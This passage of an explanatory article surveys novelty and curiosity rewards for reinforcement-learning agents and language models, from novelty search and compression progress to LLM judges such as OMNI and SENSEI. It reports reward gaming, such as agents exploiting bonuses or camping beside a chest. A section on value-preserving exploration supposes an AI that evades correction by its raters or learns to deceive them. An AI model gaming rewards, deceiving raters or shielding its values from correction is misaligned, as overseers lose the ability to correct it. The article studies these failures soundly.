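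A more obvious bonus, proportional to the number of pixels the object fills in the image, worked well on some tasks but badly on lifting, where success was 48% instead of 95%. One agent rewarded this way tended to get close to the object so that it looked large, instead of doing anything with it.

It is also not clear how much of the improvement comes from directing the robot to the right place. On a knob-turning task, the method still outperformed the methods it was compared with, even though the region the vision model marked overlapped the true one by less than 1% on average. Learning to reproduce the marked regions may help train the network even when they are in the wrong place.

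### Novel and correct

Mathematics problems offer a clearer test of which novelty is worth having, because a program can check the final answer. The usual way to train a language model on them is to sample a group of answers to each problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured how much this training reduces variety by comparing a model's correct answers with and without it. On a set of school arithmetic problems, an index of variety in the equations was 0.59 without the training and 0.38 with it. The loss matters when a user can sample many answers and check them, because 16 answers that use the same method are little better than one.

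Developers could reward randomness in the model's output. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that this makes the model less accurate, and that variety is worth having only among correct answers. Several recent methods therefore put the novelty bonus behind a gate. In the version by Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, the bonus is:

- 0 if the answer is wrong
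- 1 − (its similarity to the most similar stored answer to the same problem) if it is right

A correct answer with a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest neighbour receives a reward of 0.1, and one with a similarity of 0.4 receives 0.6. A wrong answer receives no reward, however original it is.

Hu and colleagues trained a small model with 1.7 billion parameters and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. The gated bonus alone raised the average accuracy of a single answer from 47.1% to 51.1%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer out of 16 rose from 66.4% to 70.6%.

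Even with the gate, too large a bonus can reduce accuracy. In a version with an extra search mechanism, single-answer accuracy was 48.0% with no novelty bonus, 52.0% with the standard one, and 41.6% with one five times as large. Wrong answers earned no bonus in any of these runs, so the larger bonus presumably led the model to prefer unusual methods to reliable ones.

Rewarding variety also requires deciding what makes two correct answers different. Counting new four-word sequences rewards paraphrase. When Hu and colleagues used that measure in place of similarity in meaning, the 16-answer figure was 68.2% instead of 73.2%. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures novelty by how improbable the reasoning is under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. If the model in training supplied the probabilities, the standard would drift as the model changed, and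 the signal would fade. Different measures can also rank models in opposite orders. In the comparison of diversity among correct answers, one method built to increase variety scored higher than the original model for equations (0.99 versus 0.48) but lower for wording (0.29 versus 0.55) on a set of olympiad problems.

Checking only the final answer ignores the reasoning. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training on final answers still favours sound reasoning. A novelty bonus could work against that tendency, because a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer is likely to be unusual.

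Many questions have no answer that a program can check. *DARL* (2026) handles these by rewarding answers that differ moderately from a reference answer, within a set range. This relies on the assumption that good answers lie near the reference, which is much less reliable than checking a sum.

The gate doesn't help on the problems where exploration matters most. If every answer in a group is wrong, none of them earns a bonus, and the model learns nothing about which came closest. To make use of these failures, Hu and colleagues search the wrong answers for the partial solution that the model wrote with the least uncertainty, and have the model continue from there. Uncertainty was only modestly correlated with later success (−0.23). Used alone, this method raised single-answer accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered 16-answer accuracy by 1.2. Combined with the novelty bonus, it raised them by 4.9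 and 6.8 points, respectively.

### When the goal points the wrong way

The trouble with failed answers is one case of a broader objection to filtering novelty by its value for a goal. Steps that are necessary for reaching the goal may look useless or even counterproductive until the agent has reached it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive when following the measure of progress leads a search away from the solution. They propose dropping the measure and rewarding only novelty, a method called novelty search.

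They tested it by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The algorithm makes small random changes to a population of networks, scores them, and breeds from the highest-scoring ones. In the goal-directed version, a network's score depended on how close the robot was to the goal when time ran out. The hard maze had dead ends that stopped near the goal, while the only route to the goal first led away from it. A robot that had begun to learn this route therefore scored worse than one stuck in a dead end near the goal.

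Novelty search used the same algorithm but scored each robot by the average distance from its final position to the nearest final positions of other robots, both current and archived. A robot scored low if it stopped in the same dead end as another, and high if it stopped in a part of the maze where no others had stopped, even if it was no closer to the goal.

Each method had 40 runs on the hard maze, with up to 250,000 trials per run. Novelty search solved it in 39 runs. The goal-directed search solved it in 3, and a control that selected networks at random solved it in 4, so selecting for progress towards the goal worked no better than selecting at random. On an easier maze, novelty search and the goal-directed search always succeeded, but the goal-directed search needed about three times as many trials, averaging 56,334 against 18,274. The networks it found were also nearly three times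 as large.

This is strong evidence against rewarding distance covered towards a goal. It does not refute the value of information, which, if the agent could calculate it, would include the chance that a route leading away from the goal later turns back towards it. But that calculation needs a good idea of where unexplored routes lead, and an agent with such an idea would hardly need to explore. The agent has only rough estimates, which are least accurate in deceptive problems. The method of Chen and colleagues could run into the same difficulty. If the task-only policy has settled in a dead end that gives a small reward, an exploring policy that crosses less rewarding areas collects less reward, so α rises and the exploring policy is pulled back towards the dead end.

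Novelty search also depends partly on knowledge of the goal. Lehman and Stanley chose to compare robots' final positions because the task was to reach a place. Had they compared wheel speeds, they might have bred robots that drove in many different ways but all hit the same wall. The maze's outer walls also limited where robots could find novelty. When the researchers removed two of them, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Goal-directed search succeeded in 2, which is not significantly different, so the goal was not a good guide either.

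### Setting a floor

The same two researchers had already proposed a compromise in 2010 for searches that waste effort on irrelevant behaviour. The designer sets a minimal criterion that every behaviour must meet. The search excludes behaviours that fail and selects among the rest only for novelty. In the maze with missing walls, the criterion could be that the robot must finish inside the maze. This would rule out behaviours that end in the empty space outside without penalising a robot for moving away from the goal.

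A goal ranks every behaviour, so a robot 10 metres away scores better than one 20 metres away, and following that ranking can mislead the search. A minimal criterion accepts both without ranking them. The correctness gates used with language models work in roughly the same way, since all correct answers pass and the bonus then favours the unusual ones.

Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, extended the idea by evolving mazes together with the agents that solve them. An agent must solve at least one maze to reproduce, and a maze must be solvable by at least one agent. Neither population has any other target. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and of successful paths through them.

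Someone still has to choose how strict the criterion is. If the robot must finish within a few metres of the goal, the criterion brings back the original deception, because it excludes the early part of the only route that works. If the robot only has to move, nearly every behaviour passes and the search goes back to collecting trivial ones. When nothing in the starting population passes, the criterion gives the search no direction, just as a language model gets no direction from a group of answers that are all wrong.

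### Refusing what would change one's values

All these methods assume that the agent's values stay fixed while it explores. But training on what it finds may change those values, and so change how it judges later exploration. Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their designers intend, have suggested that a capable agent might guard against this itself by trying new things unless they seem likely to corrupt its present values.

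Suppose developers reward an AI system whenever people approve of its answers. Early in training, it earns approval by being honest and helpful, so training strengthens those habits rather than a desire for approval itself. Later it becomes capable enough to see that it could also win approval by deceiving people, and that succeeding would make it more deceptive. Because it now cares about honesty, it doesn't try deceiving people, so training never reinforces deception.

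This works only if the system doesn't stumble on deception by accident, and it plausibly won't if a successful deception takes many particular steps. When the system explores deliberately, it must also follow its own sense of what is worth trying. A sceptic can reply that training in a varied environment rewards a general habit of trying things in case they turn out well, and that this habit would lead the system towards manipulating people whatever scruples it had early on.

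The counterargument is that the habit would acquire exceptions. People who notice that a new pursuit has made them worse often regret it and become choosier, which might be why someone can be curious about mathematics and art but not about a life of crime. It is unclear what would make an AI system choosier in the way regret does for people. If its values have changed, it will judge the change by the new values and may see nothing wrong. A more cautious habit of sticking to what has worked before might also win out over both versions. None of these arguments rests on an experiment, and which habit would prevail probably depends on details of training they don't specify.

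Even a perfect filter would protect whatever values the agent happened to have. Suppose the people who rated the agent's early answers liked being agreed with, so it learned to value agreement where its designers wanted candour. Later raters would reward it for telling a user that a business plan is bad. But the agent expects that giving such answers would make it less agreeable, which is corruption by its present values, so it never tries. The raters then have no candid answers to reward, and training doesn't correct the fault.

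The honest system and the agreeable one follow the same rule. Neither can tell correction from corruption by checking whether its values would change, because correction and corruption would both change them. The value of information can't distinguish them either, because it measures every discovery against the agent's current values.

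## Beauty as a guide to novelty

An agent can also judge a discovery, without consulting its goals, by how much the discovery simplifies its description of what it has already seen. For example, a physicist who knows Newton's law of gravity can describe any number of falling apples far more briefly than by listing their positions. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 proposed rewarding agents for improving their predictions, built a general theory of curiosity on this kind of compression. In this theory, observers find data beautiful when they can describe them briefly, and interesting while they are still finding shorter descriptions. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) argues that the theory also accounts for much of science, art, music and humour.

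### Counting the bits saved

The observer in this theory has a compressor, a program that finds regularities in data and uses them to store the data in fewer bits. Any good predictor can serve as one. An agent that expects the sun to rise every day needs to record only the days when it doesn't. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010) gives the definitions:

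beauty = −(number of bits the observer needs to describe the data)

interestingness = the rate at which beauty is increasing

Both depend on who is looking, and both change as the observer learns. The agent's reward is the number of bits it saves when its compressor improves:

intrinsic reward = bits needed by the old compressor − bits needed by the new compressor

Both compressors must describe the same data, the agent's whole history so far. Otherwise, an agent could appear to improve by walking from a busy street into a dark room, where everything is easier to describe. The count also includes the bits needed to specify the compressor itself, because otherwise a compressor could contain a copy of the history and seem to describe it using almost no bits.

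Suppose an agent studies three sequences, each 1,000 bits long.

| Sequence | Bits before study | Bits after study | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same digit throughout | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Digits that follow a hidden rule | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

By this definition the constant sequence is the most beautiful of the three, but it gives the agent no reward because the agent already knew how to describe it. The coin flips give no reward because no amount of study shortens their description. The third sequence gives a total reward of 800 bits. If the agent takes ten hours to work out the rule at a steady pace, the sequence's interestingness is 80 bits an hour for those ten hours and zero afterwards.

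Further examples of the same rule are boring too. For example, if 150 of the final 200 bits describe the rule and 50 describe the details of this sequence, a second sequence with the same rule takes 50 bits from the start, and the agent can't compress it further.

The filter therefore rejects the noisy television and the drawers of random numbers. Memorising a number only moves its bits from the agent's record of the world into its compressor, so their combined length stays the same. A discovery that connects many old observations gets the most reward, because it shortens the description of all of them.

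Because the reward depends on the change in beauty, an agent won't settle for what is already simple. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues have proposed agents that act to make their surroundings predictable, and critics ask why such an agent wouldn't go into a dark room and stay there. Schmidhuber answers that his agent would leave as soon as it could predict the room, because it could make no further progress there.

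The agent can also learn to predict where it is likely to make progress. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise. After opening a few of each, the agent needs only the rule "open the next red box" to find another easy pattern, even though it has never seen inside that box.

Schmidhuber argues for giving agents a drive to find regularities because a short explanation of the past usually helps to predict the future, which is useful for almost any goal. He concedes that one can always design an environment in which this drive makes the agent do worse.

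### Knowing how much is left to find

No general method can find the shortest description of a set of data, so every real compressor misses some patterns. A short program can generate all the digits of π, but they look random to any predictor that checks only for statistical patterns, and an agent with such a predictor would find them as boring as static. Schmidhuber accepts this because, in his theory, interestingness depends on what the observer can learn.

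Measuring progress takes a lot of computation, even with a crude compressor. An agent that tested two compressors on its whole history at each of a million steps would have to make about a trillion predictions. It could run the tests less often, but the reward would then arrive long after the action that earned it, making it hard to tell which action that was. Schmidhuber's early systems looked at only part of the history or replaced the measurement altogether. In one from 1997, two programs propose experiments to each other and bet on the results. They bet only when they predict different outcomes, and the loser's stake goes to the winner, so each program gains by finding regularities that the other hasn't found.

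Another problem is that the formula gives the value of studying something only after the agent has studied it. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) therefore redefines interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from further effort. Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat the agent's experience and a new object as one string of bits, and ask how the length of the shortest description found so far shrinks as computing time increases. The length may stay the same for a long time and then drop suddenly when a program finds a new regularity.

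They prove that the chance of another drop falls exponentially with the time since the last one. For instance, if the chance halved with each unit of time without a drop, it would be about one in a thousand after ten units. Expected progress also depends on which strings the agent initially assumes are likely. Tests on three very simple kinds of computer, including a row of cells that update by a fixed rule, agreed with the theory.

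This lets an agent decide when to move on using only a record of when it last made progress. But the result is an average over everything a computer could produce, and none of the three test systems was an agent exploring a world. An agent that relied on it would also abandon the rare problem that can be solved only after a very long search. For example, Schmidhuber's hidden rule and the digits of π both look random until someone finds the program that generates them.

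### Staged discoveries

When Schmidhuber presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that science and art are poor ways to earn this reward. He argued that an agent could earn more by building a device that encrypts very regular data, shows the agent the encrypted data, and then reveals the key.

Suppose the device prints a million bits that look like noise and then displays the 256-bit key that generated them. The agent can replace the million bits with the key and a short program. That saves nearly a million bits, more than a thousand times the reward for finding the hidden rule in the table. The next key is unrelated to the last, so the device can repeat this indefinitely.

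The weakness is in how the rewards add up. Over the agent's lifetime, they sum to the number of bits its observations took to describe when they arrived, minus the number they take at the end. The agent can increase this sum either by understanding the world better or by taking in more data that look like gibberish at first and end up simple.

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, discusses a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk and works out when it holds. The objection fails if the agent counts only the length of a description, not its running time. Before seeing the key, such an agent could describe the noise with a short program that tries every possible key until one reproduces the first few hundred bits. Learning the key would then barely shorten that description. But no physical computer could try all the 256-bit keys, so the objection holds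 for agents with limited computing power, which are the agents compression progress is meant for.

The theory contains a partial defence. Schmidhuber's agent records its own actions, so if it chose the key, the key is already in its history and a good enough compressor would use it immediately. This defence doesn't work against a device that picks its own keys, because the agent's record of its actions doesn't include them.

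Looks suggests weighting the savings by the importance of the data, so that the agent gets some credit for compressing the contents of books or images of faces but none for compressing the output of the device. He admits that this is less elegant. It also loses much of the theory's appeal, because someone now has to tell the agent which data matter.

### Scoring progress on a fixed test

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, close this loophole by rewarding the agent for improving its predictions on a fixed set of examples, which it can neither choose nor inspect. The agent may still train on any data it chooses. If its error on the fixed set goes from 5 to 3 to 4 to 2, the rewards are 2, −1 and 2, which add up to the total improvement of 3. No other sequence from 5 to 2 gives a larger total. Static can't keep producing rewards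 because the agent's error on it can't fall below the noise level.

The negative reward is needed because otherwise a model could repeatedly forget something and earn a new reward for relearning it. In one experiment, a model that did this collected a reward of 1.42 but ended up slightly worse than it began. Chartouny and colleagues recommend measuring learning progress by the size of every change, regardless of its direction, but this would reward the forgetting as well.

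Letting the agent supply the test data distorts the measure of progress more. When Mittal and Gupta scored a model on its own training stream, it appeared to make about 40 times as much progress as it did on the fixed test set. A fixed set also becomes misleading if the model can memorise it. A model trained directly on a set of 24 examples seemed to improve by 2.39, while its error on fresh examples rose by 1.50.

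They also tested whether the reward helps in choosing what to learn. A model had 5,000 training steps to divide among 24 families of learnable grid puzzles and eight families of pure noise. The same algorithm chose the families each time, and only the reward guiding it changed.

| Reward guiding the choice | Share of training spent on noise | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the fixed set | 21.9% | 38.7% |
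| None (random choice) | 25.0% | 37.6% |
| Random Network Distillation | 25.1% | 37.1% |
| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 17.9% | 34.7% |
| Prediction error | 50.4% | 33.8% |
| None (told which families are learnable) | 0% | 39.1% |

Compression progress outperformed every other method that wasn't told which families were learnable. It beat random choice by only about one percentage point, but even perfect knowledge of which families were learnable added just 1.5 points. The model still spent more than a fifth of its training on noise, so the agent was not quick to leave it, despite the proof that noise can't yield reward forever.

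A fixed test limits curiosity as well as cheating. The total reward can't exceed the agent's initial error on the test, so an agent meant to keep discovering things will eventually run out of reward, even if it still has much to learn. Whoever chooses the test examples also decides which regularities count as progress, so an agent tested only on grid puzzles gets no reward for discovering gravity.

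### Whether boredom is universal

Yudkowsky's objection to the encrypting device is part of a broader argument about human values. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argues that human boredom is a particular value, which an intelligent agent wouldn't acquire merely because it needs information.

Human boredom is selective. People tire of playing the same level of a video game, even if a few pixels change colour. Yet nobody wants to become bored with breathing, or with changing their mind in response to evidence, although they repeat both processes all their lives. Yudkowsky suggests that people should want novelty between the low-level processes that keep them going and the high-level ones that make them who they are.

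A rational agent must sometimes stop using its best method to look for a better one, but it need not value novelty for its own sake. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent that wants only paperclips would at first put a great deal of effort into research. As improvements became rarer, it would do less research and make more paperclips, and eventually it would just repeat the best method it knew. The value of information also falls as time runs out. Evolution, by contrast, gave people a liking for novelty as a means of exploring, and they came to want it for its own sake.

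Some form of boredom is useful to any agent while there is something better to find, because an efficient searcher leaves an area once it has exhausted it. But the need to search efficiently doesn't explain why anyone would still want new music after finding the best song.

Schmidhuber's best answer is that his agent's drive to explore is part of its reward from the start. The agent doesn't need to derive boredom from another goal, so the drive doesn't fade when exploring stops serving one. This drive also gives the right result in several of Yudkowsky's cases. Recolouring the pixels of a familiar game level reveals no new regularity, so the level stays boring. In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his own mind to enjoy carving table legs, and has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because the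 last leg teaches the character nothing new, and an agent driven by compression progress would have stopped long before for the same reason.

Yudkowsky's account of fun is close to Schmidhuber's. Yudkowsky writes that "learning is fun, but it uses up fun". Someone working on their first Rubik's Cube learns about sequences of moves that swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and about positions that no sequence can reach. They learn less from a larger cube because those lessons carry over. But the lessons may also bring harder problems within reach, such as inventing group theory, so a mind that keeps growing needn't run out of fun.

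Human judgment and compression progress disagree about the encrypting device. A person sees each new key as the same trick with different pixels, but learning it produces a large gain in compression because the old key was no help with the new data. People seem to count how many lessons they learn, and to value a lesson more if it applies to many problems. Compression progress is measured in bits saved, which is a fair measure of how widely a lesson applies as long as the agent can't create the data it applies to.

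Schmidhuber could add a reward for whatever else people value, since his framework already allows external rewards. He could also give the agent a compressor and a history more like a person's. Either change would bring the agent's boredom closer to ours, but the resemblance would come from copying human preferences, which is roughly Yudkowsky's point.

People may not share a single kind of boredom that an AI could copy. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that many people happily play the same racing game thousands of times, or spend their careers repeating one successful approach. Some of these people may be learning more than it appears.

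### What people call beautiful

The theory explains human taste best where familiarity matters. If people store a face as a prototype plus its differences from that prototype, a face close to the prototype takes few bits to store and should look beautiful. Schmidhuber uses this to explain why many people prefer faces like their own, which they see every day in the mirror. He also suggests that a listener choosing a song will avoid both one they have just heard ten times and one whose rhythm and harmony are completely strange. On this view, Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is harder to hear, and listeners who have studied its rules tend to like it more.

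Taken literally, though, the definition makes a blank wall more beautiful than any painting. Schmidhuber avoids this by comparing only patterns that the observer regards as comparable, such as one face with another, but the theory doesn't specify which patterns those are. He also excludes beauty that comes from other pleasures, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that someone associates with their first kiss. This makes the theory harder to refute, because when something beautiful doesn't compress well, a defender can attribute its beauty to one of those other pleasures.

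Schmidhuber proposed a direct test in 2008. People would learn to predict sequences of events and report how rewarding they found it. The reported reward should peak when their predictions were improving fastest. The experiments on learning progress, which found a small effect, come close to this test, but they measured choices in games rather than the sense of beauty.

Research on interest rather than beauty gives the theory some support. *Cube Query Interestingness* (Gkitsakis, Kaloudis and colleagues, 2023) cites psychological work which found that people become interested in things they judge to be new or complex and also believe they can understand. In the paper's own study of people querying a database, no single quality determined how interesting a result was. Surprise and relevance to the user's aims seemed to matter most, but compression progress has no term for relevance.

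Looks points out another mismatch, in timing. People tend to discount future rewards so steeply at first that their preferences reverse as the rewards get closer. Suppose the value of a reward is its size divided by one plus the delay in days. Someone offered 10 now or 15 tomorrow takes the 10, because the 15 is worth only 7.5. Ten days before the same choice, the two are worth 0.91 and 1.25, so the person plans to wait for the 15. Such a person would spoil a detective story by turning to the last page. Looks suggests that people most enjoy works that prevent this by revealing their patterns slowly, even if a more patient observer could get more out of something else.

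These mismatches weaken the theory as an account of human psychology more than as a design for agents. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that an artificial learner, whose architecture and knowledge differ from a person's, may make progress where a person would learn nothing. An agent that followed its own sense of beauty perfectly could therefore spend its time on discoveries that no person would want.

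## Language models as judges of what is interesting

People can't judge which of millions of possible tasks are interesting while an agent trains. A language model can, and it has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people write about what excites or bores them. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) proposes using a language model as a model of interestingness, which judges whether a new task is worth learning. The team includes Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who invented novelty search.

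Language models can be used to judge what is interesting in open-ended systems, which should keep producing new and learnable things without a fixed end goal. Such a system never runs out of tasks to practise, so what it learns depends heavily on which ones it chooses.

### The trouble with formulas

Learning progress rules out tasks that are impossible or already easy, but it leaves many learnable ones that nobody would care about. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware. There are 151,200 ways to lay six different pieces in ten places, and an agent that had to learn each arrangement separately could make progress on all of them, even though a person would consider them one skill.

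If a designer added a rule that an arrangement counts as new only when at least three pieces have moved, the agent would move three pieces each time. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A formula may match people's judgements of the behaviour its designer had in mind, but an agent that maximises it will look for the easiest way to score well. The agent that fired its weapon to change the picture did this, and so did the one that drove in and out of a maze to reshuffle the banks.

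People can recognise an interesting problem without being able to define one, and Zhang and colleagues argue that language models have absorbed this ability from human writing. However, the failure of past formulas doesn't show that every formula must fail, and a language model's verdict is also a measure. Zhang and colleagues accept this second point. They expect that a generator trained to produce tasks the model rates as interesting would eventually produce uninteresting tasks that still got high ratings, and they suggest correcting the model with new human ratings. OMNI itself creates little of this risk because the language model influences which tasks the agent practises, while the agent earns reward only for completing them.

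### How OMNI picks a task

OMNI first gives each task a weight based on learning progress, measured as how much the agent's success rate on that task has recently risen or fallen. The agent practises tasks with higher weights more often.

The language model then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring ones. Its prompt describes the environment, states that the agent's goal is to learn as many different skills as possible, and lists what the agent already does well. OMNI first puts the task with the highest success rate, say "collect wood", on the interesting list. It then prompts the model to pick out the other tasks that would be boring for an agent that can collect wood, such as "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood". OMNI adds the remaining task with the highest success rate, perhaps "place table", to the interesting list and prompts the model again, repeating this until every task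 has a label.

Finally, OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. If the agent were progressing equally fast on 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones, this would raise the share of practice it spends on the interesting tasks from 14% to more than 99%.

### Tests in three environments

Zhang and colleagues ran their main test in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which players gather materials and make tools. They removed the survival parts of the game, leaving 15 tasks, such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe. They called these interesting and added 90 boring repeats, such as collecting two pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They ran each method 10 times, for 100 million steps each time.

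The second environment was BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows instructions such as "go to a ball, then open a door". The third was a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. There, GPT-4 invented tasks three at a time and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned. A task counted as learned if the agent's success rate was at least 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, or at least 60% in the kitchen.

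| Tasks learned | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI (1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen (unlimited) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the agent trained with OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks than the agent trained with learning progress (roughly 68 against 46), although it hardly practised them. An agent that can find and mine iron once already has most of the skills it needs to mine it five times.

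The BabyAI result is small in absolute terms. Across all 1,364 tasks, the average success rate was 0.75% with OMNI and 0.59% with learning progress alone. Both rates were low because most of the tasks were far too hard for any of the agents.

The kitchen result is weaker evidence of taste than it appears in the table, because GPT-4 may have won mainly by proposing tasks that were possible. The two comparison methods drew their tasks from randomly generated code, which could require up to ten conditions in sequence. One task required a broken egg, followed by sliced bread and a potato in the sink. GPT-4 was shown what the agent could already do and proposed small extensions. For instance, when the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, GPT-4 proposed picking up the knife.

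### Who decided what was boring

Zhang and colleagues tested how well the language model sorted tasks by comparing it with an oracle, a list they had written themselves. For Crafter, they labelled the 15 original tasks interesting and everything else boring. Agents trained with the oracle did about as well as agents trained with OMNI, and nearly all the differences could have been due to chance.

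But the experimenters had decided which tasks were boring, and they gave the language model examples of the right answers. The first example in the Crafter prompt describes a player who can collect wood and labels collecting two or three pieces of wood as uninteresting. The model therefore had to extend a pattern from its prompt. A rule that skipped any task with a number in its name would have matched the oracle exactly. The Crafter test is good evidence that ignoring repeats speeds up learning, but weak evidence that the language model could identify on its own which tasks to ignore.

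Two further tests used other kinds of boring task. In one, the researchers added combinations of tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The agent learned 96 tasks with OMNI, 101 with the oracle and 67 with learning progress alone. In the other, they added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". The language model labelled the synonyms boring, as most people would. This was a mistake, because the agent knew no English and had to learn each phrase separately. It learned 307 tasks with OMNI, barely more than the 302 with learning progress alone and well below the 389 with the oracle. When the researchers told the language model that the agent didn't understand synonyms, OMNI's total rose to 393.

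The synonym test shows a weakness of relying on human judgment. The language model had learned what is repetitive for a person, which differed from what was repetitive for the agent. One sentence in the prompt fixed the problem, but someone first had to notice the mistake and work out its cause.

### Checking new tasks against an archive

In the kitchen, GPT-4 could invent new tasks but not new environments. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has language models write the whole environment as program code, including the simulated world, the reward and the test for success. The system can use the same world for different tasks, such as hitting a moving target with a ball or steering the ball around it.

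The system keeps an archive of every task it has tried, whether or not the agent succeeded. It gives a language model a few similar tasks from the archive, and the model proposes a different one that the agent could plausibly learn. Because the model sees only part of the archive, it may propose a task that already exists in another part. In a second prompt, the model therefore compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the whole archive, and the system discards the proposal before any training if the model judges it uninteresting. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who gets an idea from a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new. They also note that language models are often better at evaluating ideas than at producing them.

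They ran the full system five times with a small simulated robot. In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6. After crossing a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, it crossed one with both. When it failed an obstacle course, the system proposed a similar course with fewer obstacles. In a longer demonstration, they generated 200 tasks but skipped the training and assumed the robot could solve all of them.

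It is hard to tell how much the second check contributes. It rejected only one task in the run with 16 successes. A version without any judgment of interest produced a significantly narrower range of tasks, but it lacked both the second check and the first prompt's request for interesting tasks, so either could explain the difference.

Their main measure of progress has a similar problem. It counts the invented tasks that the system solves and a language model rates as interesting. A system that already filters its tasks with a language model has an advantage on this test, and the test would miss any error that both models share. The researchers asked 50 people whether the robot had completed its tasks, but not whether the tasks were interesting. The participants' answers agreed with the automatic check 72.7% of the time.

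The same laboratory, led by the computer scientist Jeff Clune, also used GPT-4 to choose which saved position in a game an agent should return to and explore from. According to Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, this agent won 22 of 25 coin-collecting games in a maze, while four other methods won none. The other methods had no saved positions, so some of the advantage probably came from being able to return to them and not from GPT-4's choices.

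### An agent that waits by the chest

OMNI needs a written description of each task, which a robot that works from camera images doesn't have. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) uses images instead. An agent first explores by seeking situations where its models' predictions differ. GPT-4 then picks the more interesting image from each of a set of pairs collected during this exploration, and a smaller network learns to give higher scores to the images GPT-4 picked. That network can score every new image the agent sees without GPT-4, and the agent's world model learns to predict these scores for imagined situations.

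In this system the judge's opinion is part of the reward, so the agent gains by satisfying it. The researchers tested an agent with the judge's opinion as its only reward. In one game, the agent had to find a key and use it to open a chest. GPT-4 gave high scores to pictures of the agent next to the chest with the key, and the agent learned to go there and stay without opening the chest. Opening the chest ended the game, so if each step beside it earned 1 point and 200 steps remained, opening it would forfeit 200 points.

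The full system adds a reward for disagreement:

reward = interest + β × disagreement among models

The weight β is small while the agent is somewhere dull, so the agent heads for something interesting. Once the interest score passes a threshold, β increases and the agent tries actions whose results it can't yet predict, such as opening the chest. With this reward, the agent opened the chest much more often than with interest alone, and more often than an agent that sought only disagreement.

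A robot arm at a simulated desk also handled most objects more often with the combined reward. When it sought only disagreement, it mostly stretched out. Interest alone, on the other hand, gave the agent no reason to do anything once it had reached an interesting place. These results come from three runs per method, but they suggest that GPT-4's preferences and the agent's own uncertainty compensate for each other's faults.

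The images limit what the judge can assess. GPT-4's choices became less reliable when the arm hid an object, so the researchers gave it a second camera angle. The scores also partly reinforced whatever the first round of exploration happened to find.

### Predicting progress instead of judging taste

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to predict how likely the agent is to succeed at each goal, rather than what people would find interesting. The system compares these predictions with those of an earlier version of the model to estimate where the agent is making progress.

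MAGELLAN addresses a weakness of learning progress, which normally can't be assessed for a goal until the agent has tried it several times. It uses a language model that represents similar goals in similar ways, so success at growing one plant raises the predicted chance of success at growing others. The experiments used a text game with 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible. Only about 25 goals involved growing a carnivore, which first requires growing plants and then a herbivore. The agent trained with MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. The only other method tested that did so used the experimenters' own grouping of the goals. It learned faster because all the impossible goals were in one group, which made them easy to avoid.

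On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rate was off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. MAGELLAN had to learn to make these predictions from the agent's results. It did poorly when the researchers kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only a small network on top. General knowledge from text was not enough to predict what this agent could learn, which fits the mistake OMNI made with synonyms.

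Better predictions of progress might solve the silverware problem. If learning a few arrangements taught the agent to make the rest, MAGELLAN should predict success at all of them, and the agent would move on. The agent wouldn't have that reason to leave a million drawers containing unrelated numbers, because it would have to learn each number separately. In the text game, the experimenters counted every possible goal as worth learning, so the test doesn't show how well the method would handle trivial goals.

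### Surprise as a guide to hypotheses

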